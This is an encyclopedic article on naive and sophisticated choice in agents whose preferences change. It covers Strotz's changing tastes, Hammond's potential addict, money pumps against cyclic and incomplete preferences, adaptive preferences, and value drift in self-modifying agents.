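# Naive choice in agents that change their own preferences

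## What does it mean to choose naively when the choice changes the chooser?

Naive choice, an idea from economics and decision theory, is one way of making a series of decisions. In these fields, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A naive agent works out which plan looks best to it now, takes the first step, and assumes it will take the rest. This assumption causes no problems while the agent's wants stay the same, but if they change along the way, the agent may drop the plan halfway through and end up with an outcome it never intended.

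An agent's preferences can change because time passes or a temptation gets close. Sometimes the agent's own choice changes them, as when a person takes an addictive drug or a program rewrites the code that will make its next decision. The first choice then alters the agent that makes the second. Such an agent can run into a money pump, which is a series of offers, each acceptable when made, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. It can also suffer value drift, accepting every change in a series and ending up with values it would have refused at the start. Both problems begin with preferences that depart from the textbook pattern.

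### Standard and non-standard preferences

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a preference relation. For any options x and y, the relation specifies whether the agent ranks x at least as high as y, written x ≽ y. If x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not, the agent prefers x to y, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between x and y.

The relation is complete if, for any two options x and y, at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. An agent that meets both conditions can rank all its options from best to worst, with ties allowed. Hammond and Zank, in *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty*, give maximising such an ordering as the standard rationality hypothesis for choices whose consequences are certain. A third condition, that the ordering stays the same from one decision to the next, is important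 for choices made over time but unnecessary in a theory of one-off choices. Preferences count as non-standard here if they fail any of the three conditions.

Cyclic preferences are not transitive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Jay can take one of three jobs. Job A is very stimulating and pays badly, job B is somewhat stimulating and pays decently, and job C is dull and pays very well. Jay prefers A to B because the extra pay is too small to make him give up the more stimulating work, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But the difference in pay between A and C is large enough that he prefers C to A. His preferences are complete because he has one for every pair of jobs, but no job is best because for each one there is another he prefers.

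Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, Kay is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting, and for her neither is better. Adding a seventh day to the holiday doesn't settle her choice, as it would if she were indifferent. Kay has a preference gap between the two options, which differs from indifference in that a small improvement to either option doesn't settle the choice. Philosophers still disagree about whether any two options are really like this, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree much more widely that people often treat options this way.

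Preferences that change over time can still be coherent at each point in time. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) defines changing tastes for a consumer who spreads her wealth over three periods. Her first-period preferences have the utility function U¹(c₁, c₂, c₃), and her second-period preferences have U²(c₂, c₃ | c₁), where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes in each period. Her tastes have changed if, for some fixed c₁, no strictly increasing transformation turns U¹ into U². Such a transformation changes the utility values but preserves the ranking of options, so her tastes have changed if her first-period and second-period preferences rank some pair of futures differently.

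### Four ways through a decision tree

An agent making a single choice needs only a ranking of its options, but an agent making a series of choices also needs some view about what it will do later. Theorists draw such a series as a tree whose branches lead to further choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the standard example, Ulysses sailing past the sirens. He can have his crew tie him to the mast and reach Ithaca humiliated. Or he can sail free, hear the song, and then choose between sailing on to Ithaca with his dignity and staying on the island for good. Before he embarks, he ranks sailing free and getting home first, the mast second, and the island last. He also knows that the song will make him want to stay.

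A naive Ulysses treats all three endings as open to him, picks the best and sails free, but ends up on the island. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts what he will choose once he hears the song, rules out the ending he will never reach, compares the other two and asks for the ropes. His method of solving the last choice first and then working back to the present one is called backward induction. A resolute Ulysses sails free with a plan to sail on, and follows it even though by then he would rather stay. He gets the best ending, but this relies on the strong assumption that he can stick to a plan after his preferences change. A myopic Ulysses doesn't consider whether he will reach Ithaca, and sails free because the ropes are uncomfortable.

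The sophisticated Ulysses does well given what he can expect of himself, but some philosophers still fault him. They hold that his choice makes sense when he makes it, but that his course of action as a whole is worse than another that was physically open to him.

Selden and Wei turn the same ideas into procedures. Their naive consumer finds the three-period plan that maximises U¹, consumes the first-period amount, and then divides what is left to maximise U². Their sophisticated consumer first works out, for every possible first-period amount, how she would divide the remainder to maximise U². She then uses U¹ to choose the first-period amount. The resolute consumer sticks to the original plan even if her tastes change.

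In a computer model, the difference between naive and sophisticated choice can be very small. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built simulated agents that walk around a grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat and that value a reward less the longer they must wait for it. Each agent plans by simulating its own later choices, and the two types differ only in the delays they use. The naive agent keeps its current delays, as if its future self would be as far from the doughnut shop as it is now. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, which is how its future self will evaluate the shop on reaching it. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, which passes the doughnut shop, and goes into the shop instead. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route that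 avoids the shop.

Writers often conflate naive and myopic choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to "the naïve or myopic approach", and *Myopic Separability* (Kannai, Selden and Wei, 2013) notes that the field's founding paper uses the two words interchangeably. It also lists other senses of "myopic", one of which describes a plan that doesn't depend on future prices. The confusion is understandable because a naive Ulysses and a myopic one give the crew the same order.

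Naive and myopic agents choose differently when the first step of a plan requires a sacrifice. If a gym charges in January for the whole year, a naive agent who means to go every week pays, then stops going by March. A myopic agent sees only the immediate cost and keeps its money. The naive agent can therefore do worse than the myopic one, even though it planned ahead. Correcting the naive agent's wrong forecast of its own behaviour makes it sophisticated, but a myopic agent needs a different remedy because it has no forecast to correct.

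### Strotz's changing tastes

The founding paper is by the economist R. H. Strotz. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a man with a fixed stock of goods to consume between now and some final date T. Standing at date τ, he values a consumption plan C(t) at

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt, taken from 0 to T.

Here u is the satisfaction he gets at date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away that date is. Strotz illustrated both with a glass of champagne on 26 September. The man may care about that glass because the day is his birthday, a reason that is part of u and doesn't change during the year. He may also care about it more as the day approaches, and that increase comes from λ.

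Strotz proved that an agent will confirm his original plan at every later date only if he discounts the future at a constant rate. This means that λ(t), the weight he gives to utility t periods away, equals kᵗ for some constant k. Under any other λ, the relative weight of two future dates changes as they approach, and the best plan changes too.

Evans and colleagues give the example of an agent that divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days it must wait. It takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since $110 a day away is worth only 55 to it. If both rewards are thirty days further away, it prefers to wait for the $110, because 110/32 is about 3.44 and 100/31 is about 3.23. By the thirtieth day, it prefers the $100 again. An agent with a constant daily discount factor k never reverses its preference in this way, because the later reward is always worth 1.1k times the earlier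 one to it.

Strotz called a man who does not notice his own inconsistency a spendthrift. Such a man starts on the plan that seems best, then drops it when a different plan seems best, and never completes any of them. A man who does notice has two strategies. He can precommit, by binding his later self or setting up a penalty for it. Strotz did this by taking his salary in twelve instalments, when he could have taken it in nine and kept the interest. The other strategy is to plan consistently, by rejecting every plan he will not carry out and choosing the best of the rest. Later writers call this sophisticated choice.

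Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, object that Strotz's model starts from the agent's expectations, which nobody can observe directly. They propose inferring these expectations from the agent's choices among sets of options. If an agent strictly prefers a smaller set to a larger one that contains it, the agent must expect to pick one of the extra options and must wish now that it wouldn't. A naive agent never shows this preference for commitment, because it expects its later choices to match its current preferences.

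Behaviour does not always reveal whether an agent is naive. Selden and Wei describe a consumer whose tastes change and who revises her plan, yet naive and sophisticated choice give the same consumption in all three periods. She spends half her wealth in the first period whether or not she foresees the revision. A change in preferences is therefore not enough to make naivety harmful, because foreseeing the change must also affect the first choice.

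### Hammond's potential addict

Strotz's consumer changes simply because time passes, whatever he does. Strotz wrote that the consumer is each day "a different person with a new discount function". In *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976), the economist Peter Hammond gave the most important example for agents that change themselves. A potential addict can abstain from a drug or take it. If he takes it, he can then stop or carry on until he is addicted. At first he would rather take it once and stop than abstain, and would rather abstain than become addicted. Once he has taken it, he prefers addiction to stopping.

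A naive addict takes the drug, sincerely intending to stop. But taking it changes his preferences, so he continues and ends up with the outcome he had ranked last at the start.

Hammond's rankings cover whole courses of action, but a myopic agent looks only at the present step, so to describe a myopic addict we must also assume that a dose now always feels better than no dose now. He takes the drug and then takes it again, reaching the same end as the naive addict but without breaking any resolution.

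A sophisticated addict sees that taking the drug would lead to addiction, so he rules out taking it once and stopping. That leaves addiction or abstaining, and he abstains, which is his second-best outcome. A resolute addict takes the drug once and stops, even though by then he wants to continue, and gets the outcome he originally ranked first. The philosopher Edward McClennen made the case for this kind of agent in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), but whether real agents can or should behave this way remains in dispute.

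The addict's tree has the same shape as Ulysses' tree, but the addict's preferences change only if he takes the drug. Ulysses' preferences change whether or not he sails free, because he hears the song either way and the ropes only stop him from acting on it. Hammond gave this difference little weight because, in his analysis, what matters is that preferences reverse, whether the cause is outside the agent or is the agent's own earlier choice. He was right for the purpose of working out what each kind of chooser will do. Selden and Wei's notation covers both cases, since it allows second-period preferences to depend on what the consumer did in the first period.

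Whether an agent can prevent his preferences from changing matters for judging the result. Shefrin (2025) observes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time. Strotz's consumer cannot prevent this and can only bind himself or plan around it. The addict can also stay as he is. If he takes the drug, he chooses the preferences that will guide his next choice, whether or not he thinks of it that way.

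### Self-modification and two tests of endorsement

Taking the drug is therefore a self-modification, meaning a choice that changes the preferences or the decision rule by which the agent will choose later. An agent that keeps all its preferences but switches from naive to sophisticated choice also modifies itself, because it changes its decision rule. A version is the agent between one self-modification and the next. Call the first version V₀ and its successors V₁, V₂ and so on. Let x₀ be the situation that results if V₀ does not modify itself, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the situations after each successive self-modification.

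Did the chain go well? Two tests give answers that can differ.

- Does the version that takes a step endorse that step? For the step from x₀ to x₁ the judge is V₀, for the step from x₁ to x₂ it is V₁, and so on down the chain.
- Does the first version endorse the whole chain? Here V₀ is the only judge, and it compares the last situation with x₀.

In this sense, an agent endorses something if it does not prefer the alternative. This standard has to be weak for the tests to cover preference gaps.

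For the potential addict, x₀ is abstaining, x₁ is having taken the drug once and stopped, and x₂ is addiction. V₀ ranks x₁ above x₀, and V₁ ranks x₂ above x₁, so each step passes the first test. But V₀ ranks x₀ above x₂, so the chain as a whole fails the second test.

The result of the first test depends on how the agent forecasts its own behaviour. A naive V₀ judges the first step by x₁, where it plans to stop, whereas a sophisticated V₀ judges the step by x₂, where it will actually end up, and refuses. The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. When the resolute addict stops after one dose, V₀ endorses the whole course, but V₁, who stops, would rather have carried on.

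If an agent has standard preferences, passing the first test at every step guarantees passing the second. All its versions share one complete and transitive ranking, so if x₁ ≽ x₀, x₂ ≽ x₁ and so on up to the last situation, then by transitivity the last situation is at least as good as x₀. Each kind of non-standard preference breaks this argument at a different point.

Jay breaks it with a cycle, without changing his mind about anything. He starts with job C, moves to B because he prefers B to C, and moves to A because he prefers A to B. Both moves pass, and he prefers the job he started with to the one he now has. Kay breaks it with gaps. She gives up the seven-day holiday for the painting course, and then the course for the six-day holiday. At neither point does she prefer to stay where she is, and she has lost a day at the beach. (Had endorsement required a positive preference for the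 step, she would never have moved.)

When preferences change, the steps of the argument use different rankings. V₀ ranks x₁ at least as high as x₀, and V₁ ranks x₂ at least as high as x₁. Even if each ranking is complete and transitive, these two comparisons imply nothing about how V₀ ranks x₂ against x₀.

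## How can an agent with cyclic preferences pay to end up where it began?

An agent with cyclic preferences, like Jay with his three jobs, will usually pay something to switch from whichever option it holds. Anyone who can supply all three options can therefore sell them to the agent in turn, and after three sales the agent has its original option and less money.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) sets the story in a dean's office in 1955. A new recruit has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). His preferences form the same cycle as Jay's, with prestige in place of stimulating work. He pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. He is now $60 poorer with the contract he started with, and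 the dean is already suggesting C again.

### The standard money pump, trade by trade

The pump works even if the agent pays only once. Let A⁻ be the same as A except that the agent has slightly less money. The agent starts with A and receives three offers:

1. It can swap A for C. It prefers C to A, so it accepts.
2. It can swap C for B. It prefers B to C, so it accepts.
3. It can swap B for A⁻. It prefers A⁻ to B, so it accepts.

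The agent ends with A⁻, although it could have kept A without paying. The price of the third trade must be small enough that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. Gustafsson assumes that such a price always exists, because an agent that prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin. The price can be money or anything else the agent cares about.

A myopic agent takes all three trades. Naive choice is harder to apply, because no plan is best when preferences are cyclic. Gustafsson therefore uses a rule that excludes an option X only if the agent prefers some other available option both to X and to everything it likes less than X. At the start, this rule excludes A⁻, because the agent prefers A both to A⁻ and to B, the only option it likes less than A⁻. The agent may still aim for A, B or C. If it aims for B, it accepts the first two trades. By then it can no longer keep A, and it prefers A⁻ to B, so it makes the third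 trade as well. The same rule would have let it aim for A and refuse every offer, so a naive agent can end up paying to return to where it began, but need not.

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid the loss by using backward induction. It sees that it would take A⁻ over B at the third trade, so accepting the second trade would mean ending with A⁻. It prefers C to A⁻, so it will refuse the second trade. It can therefore accept the first trade and keep C, which it prefers to A. Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the standard money pump, and he builds other pumps that work against agents with foresight. But a naive agent doesn't forecast its own choices, and sometimes nobody could foresee the offers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex has a computer and $100, and three unexpected offers at $1 each leave him with the same type of computer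 and $97.

Alex may still see the pattern after a few rounds. If he then refuses a trade, he turns down something he prefers to what he has. He could instead revise his preferences so that they no longer form a cycle. Robert Nozick and others have objected that money-pump arguments must allow for this. Gustafsson replies that having to give up cyclic preferences to avoid the pump shows what was wrong with them. Whether losing money gives the agent a reason to give up cyclic preferences is a separate dispute.

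Another objection is that the agent never returns to the same option. The recruit might prefer B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A", even though he prefers A⁻ to B when he ignores how he got there. He would then refuse the last trade, consistently with his preferences. Gustafsson answers that if an agent may distinguish outcomes as finely as it likes, it can make any series of choices look consistent, and rules of rationality would forbid nothing. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and he holds that it requires indifference between A⁻ and "A⁻ when I could have kept A".

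The argument depends mostly on that last claim, and someone who thinks a missed opportunity is worth caring about will reject the claim. The objection matters less for predicting what an agent will do. A recruit who cares only about rank, salary and cash will pay, however a philosopher might redescribe the outcomes. But if he cares how he came by a contract, a dean who ignores this has misread his preferences, and the pump may fail.

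### Steps too small to notice

Some cycles are harder to dismiss than the recruit's, which looks like a confusion he could easily clear up. Gustafsson describes someone choosing between coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She prefers one lump to two and two to three, because she can't taste the difference in either case and less sugar is better for her health. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. Each preference seems sensible, and together they form a cycle.

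Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) extends this kind of cycle over a thousand steps. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between any setting and the next. Once a week he may try all the settings, and then he decides whether to stay where he is or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down.

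At every setting he prefers to move up, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain, and he would rather have stopped at 0 with nothing. His preferences are cyclic because he prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers the bottom setting to the top one.

The self-torturer can't be money-pumped, because the device won't let him return to a lower setting. But if someone sold him a way back to 0, he would give up all $10 million for it, since he prefers setting 0 with no winnings to setting 1,000 with $10 million. By Gustafsson's assumption about margins, he would also pay a little more. The following week he would be at 0 with less money than he started with, and he would again prefer setting 1 to setting 0.

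Gustafsson points out that the coffee drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three, while two lumps taste the same as three. The self-torturer's weekly trials could give him similar evidence. One setting on the dial may feel the same as 0 and the next may feel worse than 0. He can't feel the step between them, but he can discover that it has taken him further from comfort. This weakens his reason for thinking that a step does him no harm, but it doesn't remove the cycle, since he may learn all this and still want the next $10,000.

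In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman look for a solution in the nature of the self-torturer's goal. They take the ordinary principle of taking the means to one's ends and apply it to what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. Avoiding a life of pain is plausibly such a project, and so is staying slim, which Quinn compared with the self-torturer's predicament. One more bite makes no visible difference but a great many do, so an agent that considers only the next bite can ruin the project without finding any single bite that ruined it.

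### When the options are versions of the agent

The options in a cycle can also be versions of the agent itself. In one case, the agent keeps the same cyclic preference through every self-modification. Gustafsson mentions that cycles arise when someone judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever wins on at least two. A program might compare three possible versions of itself this way. From best to worst, it ranks them A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for speed; and C, A, B for low running costs. A beats B on accuracy and cost, B beats C on accuracy and speed, and C beats A on speed and cost.

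The three versions have different aims in their ordinary work, so each switch is a self-modification, but they all compare versions by the same two-out-of-three rule. If the program starts as A and the switches are cheap enough, it will pay to become C, then B, then A again. This is the standard money pump with versions in place of contracts. Each version has the whole cycle of preferences, so anyone who examined the program at any point could find the fault.

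In the other case, no version has cyclic preferences. For example, an imaginary man can live as a scholar (V1), a merchant (V2) or a politician (V3), and his way of life shapes what he wants. The numbers label sets of preferences, not their order, so he can be V1 more than once. As a scholar, he would most like to be a merchant and least like to be a politician. As a merchant, he wants power, so he would most like to be a politician and least like to be a scholar. As a politician, he wants quiet, so he would most like to be a scholar and least like to be a merchant. Each change of life costs 1 unit of wealth, too little to alter any of these rankings.

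| Version making the choice | Its ranking, best first | What it expects to remain | Total paid after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, scholar | V2, V1, V3 | V2 | 1 |
| V2, merchant | V3, V2, V1 | V3 | 2 |
| V3, politician | V1, V3, V2 | V1 | 3 |

Each row is a complete and transitive ranking. After three switches the man is a scholar again and 3 units poorer. If he is naive, he does not plan this at V1. He compares staying as he is with becoming a merchant, becoming a politician, and going round the full cycle. He ranks becoming a merchant and remaining one first, so he pays 1 unit and assumes he will not switch again. At V1 he would have refused a direct switch to V3, even for free. At V2 he pays for that switch because he now ranks the options by his new preferences.

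If the test is whether the version making a switch endorses it, every switch passes. V1 rejects the whole chain, since it would rather stay a scholar and keep the 3 units. Stopping the man after two switches would save him 1 unit but leave him a politician, which V1 ranks last. V1 would therefore be glad to see V3 pay for the third switch, but V2 would be appalled.

Noticing the pattern helps less than it did with Alex. A politician can see from his accounts that he has spent 2 units, but he can't get them back, and he still prefers scholarship to politics. His ranking contains no cycle to repair. Looking ahead would help if he knew how many offers to expect. Suppose there are exactly three and a refusal ends the series. V3 would take the last offer and become V1, the result V2 likes least, so V2 would refuse the second offer. A sophisticated V1 could then safely buy the first switch, become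 a merchant and stay one.

Gustafsson's case against cyclic preferences also doesn't cover the circle, because the agent's preferences in his examples never change. He uses this fact to answer the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compares an exploited agent to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hedden infers that a series of choices can end badly without anyone being irrational. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma depends on the players wanting different things, whereas an agent with constant preferences should be able to coordinate with itself. But V1, V2 and V3 do want different things, so Hedden's comparison suits them well. If all of them prefer more wealth to less, they would all rather the man were a scholar with his 3 units than a scholar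 without them, yet between them they spend the money.

The man may not have come back to where he began. He remembers trade and politics, and those memories might stop him from envying merchants. If they do, the returned scholar has a new ranking, which makes him a fourth version, and the cycle ends. For the cycle to continue, the last switch must restore V1's preferences completely, including its wish to become V2. People seldom change back so exactly. A program could do so by reloading its old settings, provided that nothing it has recorded in the meantime affects its choices.

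### What would stop the circle?

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker found these three rankings while working on a problem in welfare economics, which judges whether people are better off. Economists usually base that judgement on people's preferences, which is difficult if the preferences change with what people consume. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, considers a consumer whose preferences depend on the basket of goods he had in the previous period. A series of baskets is an improvement sequence if the consumer prefers each new basket to the one before it, according to the preferences that the earlier basket gave him. This is the same test as step-by-step endorsement, and von Weizsäcker wanted to know when such a sequence can return to its start.

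*The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005) suggests an answer. People tend to value their present situation more highly than they would from elsewhere. Someone with this bias moves only for a substantial improvement, and once he has moved he thinks less of the place he left. A series of improvements should therefore never bring him back. Someone with the opposite bias thinks better of a place after leaving it, so he can feel that he is improving at every step and still finish where he started.

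The formal definition of adaptive preferences is fairly weak. It requires only that whenever someone used to x prefers y to x, he still prefers y to x once he is used to y. If a Berliner would rather live in Paris, he must still prefer Paris to Berlin after he moves there. This rules out going back and forth between two options, but it allows longer cycles. Von Weizsäcker shows this with three baskets that have exactly the rankings of the scholar, the merchant and the politician. Those preferences are adaptive because the merchant is glad he is no longer a scholar, the politician is glad he is no longer a merchant, and the returned scholar is glad he is no longer a politician.

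His theorem that adaptive preferences prevent circular improvement therefore needs further conditions. For two goods, and with preferences that lag one period behind consumption, there are three:

- Continuity: a preference for one basket over another survives any small enough change in the baskets or in the consumer's tastes.
- Non-satiation: whatever his current tastes, the consumer prefers a basket with more of every good.
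- Regularity: take any basket, and draw the curve of baskets that the consumer likes exactly as much under one set of tastes and then under another. The two curves either coincide or meet only at that basket.

For more than two goods, he extends the regularity condition. If a consumer can improve from x to y and then from y to z, some mixture of x and z must also serve as the middle step, so the consumer doesn't need a detour through something very different. The summary of *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) omits these conditions and states that improvement sequences are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. His own three-basket example shows that this isn't true in general.

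The scholar's world doesn't meet the conditions, because it has only three lives and no mixture of scholar and politician that could replace the years in trade. The theorem might apply to an agent that can adjust its values by degrees, if the other conditions also hold. It doesn't guarantee that an agent choosing from a short list of versions of itself will avoid circles, however attached the agent is to its present self. Such an agent may still avoid them, since von Weizsäcker's conditions are sufficient and he doesn't claim they are necessary.

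He also gives a short proof that doesn't depend on the number of goods. It assumes that we can measure how good each basket is on one numerical scale, whatever the consumer's current preferences, and that each basket scores highest with someone who is already used to it. Write U(x; y) for the value of x to someone used to y. Then along any improvement sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on,

U(x₀; x₀) < U(x₁; x₀) ≤ U(x₁; x₁) < U(x₂; x₁) ≤ U(x₂; x₂) …

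Each strict inequality is an improvement, and each weak one comes from getting used to the new basket. The value of the current basket to its current owner keeps rising, so the sequence can't return to x₀.

This proof also shows that the three-version circle depends on disappointment. Suppose that each version gives its favourite life 3 points, its own life 2 and the remaining life 1. The scholar values the merchant's life at 3, but once he becomes a merchant he values it at only 2, because he now wants to be a politician. The same drop happens at every switch. If each new version valued its own life at least as highly as the previous version had valued it, the circle couldn't close. But this reasoning needs a common scale for different versions' values, and a preference ranking doesn't provide one.

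Ruling out circles protects an agent from paying to return to its start, but the agent can still move steadily towards something it would have refused at the start, as Hammond's potential addict does. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people will choose a path of improvements over staying put, even if they know their preferences will change on the way. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this assumption plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano and much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco, although both seem to involve adaptive preferences.

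## How does an agent with incomplete preferences lose value, and would it choose to complete them?

Because of gaps in her preferences, Kay swapped a holiday for a painting course and then swapped the course for a shorter holiday, so she lost a day at the beach. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the gaps are the problem or only the way she chose. They also disagree about whether an agent that could rewrite its own preferences would close such gaps.

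### Why a small improvement does not close a gap

Gustafsson takes the test that distinguished Kay's gap from indifference and applies it to options made worse as well as better. A souring of an option is worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, while a sweetening is better in one such respect. If an agent has a gap between A and B, there is some souring of A, written A⁻, that it likes less than A but still can't rank against B.

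If gaps didn't survive some souring, meaning a small worsening of one option, they wouldn't differ in practice from indifference. An agent with standard preferences whose every case of indifference was replaced with a gap would violate completeness but be no easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore includes surviving some souring in his definition of a gap. His substantive assumption is that gaps are symmetrical, so a gap between A and B that survives a small worsening of A also survives a small worsening of B. He reasons that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the two options compare, and that this perplexity shouldn't favour either side.

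A gap in an agent's preferences is hard to observe, because the agent still has to choose something. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) separates psychological preferences, which are naturally thought of as incomplete, from revealed preferences, which are not. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) discusses the same contrast. A single choice of B over A is equally consistent with a preference, indifference or a gap, so an observer needs several choices to distinguish them. If the agent reliably takes A over A⁻, but sometimes takes B over A and sometimes takes A⁻ over B, it probably has a gap.

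One might defend gaps in preferences on the ground that no finite mind could rank every pair of options. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to arrive at a ranking if one compares the options. Similarly, a pocket calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it can compute any of them when needed. This reply deals with limits of storage, but it doesn't help Kay, because she has compared the holiday with the course without arriving at a ranking.

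### The souring pump and the sweetening pump

Two money pumps exploit gaps, and in both the agent starts with A. In the single-souring money pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, it receives two offers:

1. It can swap A for B. It has a gap between them, so it may accept.
2. It can then swap B for A⁻. It has a gap here too, so it may accept again.

If it accepts both, it ends with A⁻ when it could have kept A. In the single-sweetening money pump, the second offer is an improved version of A:

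1. It can swap A for B. It doesn't prefer B, so it may refuse.
2. If it accepted, it can then swap B for A⁺.

An agent that refuses the first offer keeps A when it could have had A⁺. Agents lose value in the sweetening pump if they are too reluctant to trade across preferential gaps, and in the souring pump if they do so too readily.

The souring pump assumes that the agent will accept something it doesn't prefer to what it has, and that having once held A doesn't affect how it chooses between B and A⁻. The sweetening pump assumes that the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers what is on offer. Both also assume that the agent knows the offers in advance. Otherwise the loss may be due to ignorance rather than a fault in its preferences.

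Gustafsson concedes that the souring pump doesn't force anyone to pay. The agent may stop at B, and then the dealer has merely exchanged B for A. He also thinks a careful agent would refuse the first offer, because accepting can't lead to anything it prefers to A and might lead to A⁻. But he then builds another pump that turns this caution against the agent. The agent holds A, and the first offer it accepts ends the series:

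1. It can pay a small price to keep A, which leaves it with A⁻.
2. It can pay a larger price to keep A, which leaves it with A⁻⁻.
3. It can swap A for B.
4. It can swap A for B⁻.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps A without paying. A careful agent instead reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer, it has a gap between A and B⁻, so it might accept or refuse. At the third, refusing might therefore lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything it prefers to B, so it accepts B. At the second, the choice is in effect between A⁻⁻ and B, and again it might accept or refuse. At the first, refusing might lead to A⁻⁻ and can't lead to anything it prefers to A⁻, so it pays right away.

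The argument requires a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, under which what an agent should do depends only on the outcomes it can still reach. Under this principle, an agent that has just turned down B has no reason to avoid B⁻. Gustafsson treats options no longer available as sunk costs. Most defences of incomplete preferences involve rejecting the principle.

### From 10 to 3 without a bad trade

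An invented example, which doesn't come from the literature, shows how far the losses can go when the options are versions of the agent. Suppose an agent can rebuild itself, and that it values knowledge and friendship. Give each version a score (x, y), where x is how well it does at knowledge and y is how well it does at friendship. The agent has two ways of weighing them:

u = 0.6x + 0.4y

v = 0.4x + 0.6y

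The agent prefers one version to another only if both of that version's totals are higher. If one total is higher and the other lower, the agent has a preferential gap between the two versions. Every version uses the same rule to compare its options.

| Version | u | v | Change from the version before |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 6.0 | 4.0 | |
| (0, 7) | 2.8 | 4.2 | u falls, v rises |
| (5, 0) | 3.0 | 2.0 | u rises, v falls |
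| (0, 4) | 1.6 | 2.4 | u falls, v rises |
| (3, 0) | 1.8 | 1.2 | u rises, v falls |

Every step crosses a gap, so an agent that accepts anything not worse than what it has will take all four. Its knowledge score falls from 10 to 3, and its friendship score ends where it began, at 0. Each version endorses the step it makes. But both totals are far lower at the end, so every version in the chain, including the last, prefers (10, 0) to (3, 0).

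The agent could fall much further. A move from (a, 0) to (0, b) crosses a gap whenever b is between two thirds of a and one and a half times a. Below that range both totals fall and the agent refuses, and above it both rise. So the agent can move from (a, 0) to a version with just over two thirds of a in friendship, and then back to one with just over two thirds of that in knowledge, which cuts its score to just over 4/9 of what it was. Five of these round trips can take the score from 10 to about 0.17. The score never reaches zero, because the agent prefers every version in the chain to (0, 0), but enough round trips can take it below any positive number.

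The range depends on how far apart the two weightings are. If they were 0.51 and 0.49, the agent could lose only about 8% of its score in a round trip. A narrower gap makes the score fall more slowly but doesn't limit how far it can eventually fall.

But the agent would also accept the same moves in reverse, so with luckier offers it could climb from 3 back to 10. It falls only if the offers come in a bad order, whether by chance or because someone arranges them that way.

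### Rules for crossing a gap

An agent with incomplete preferences can follow different rules for choosing when it has no preference between options, and some of these rules prevent it from losing value. The rules also differ in what they require of the agent's later versions.

| Rule | Stops the souring pump? | Stops the sweetening pump? | What a successor must remember and honour |
|---|---|---|---|
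| Accept anything not worse | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Trade only for something strictly preferred (Wentworth) | Yes | No | Nothing beyond what it has now |
| Never choose what is worse than an option turned down earlier (Thornley) | Yes | Only if it also looks ahead | The options that earlier versions turned down |
| Choose among whole plans, and let earlier rankings break ties (Petersen) | Yes | Yes, if it knows the offers | Which plans were acceptable earlier |

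AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that an agent trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. In the example, an agent that follows this rule stays at (10, 0) until it can raise both totals at once. Because strict preference is transitive, each version is better than all those before it, so no successor needs a record of the past. But the agent also misses gains, since it would refuse to move from (10, 0) to (0, 8) even if it could then go on to (11, 0).

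Economists call a similar habit status quo maintenance, and behavioural economists usually explain it by assuming that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as a set of distinct agents, so nobody can judge whether her decisions make her better or worse off. He proposes explaining the habit with incomplete preferences that don't change. If the versions in a chain all share one set of incomplete preferences, as in the example, they can all agree that the chain went badly, whereas versions that each have their own preferences may disagree.

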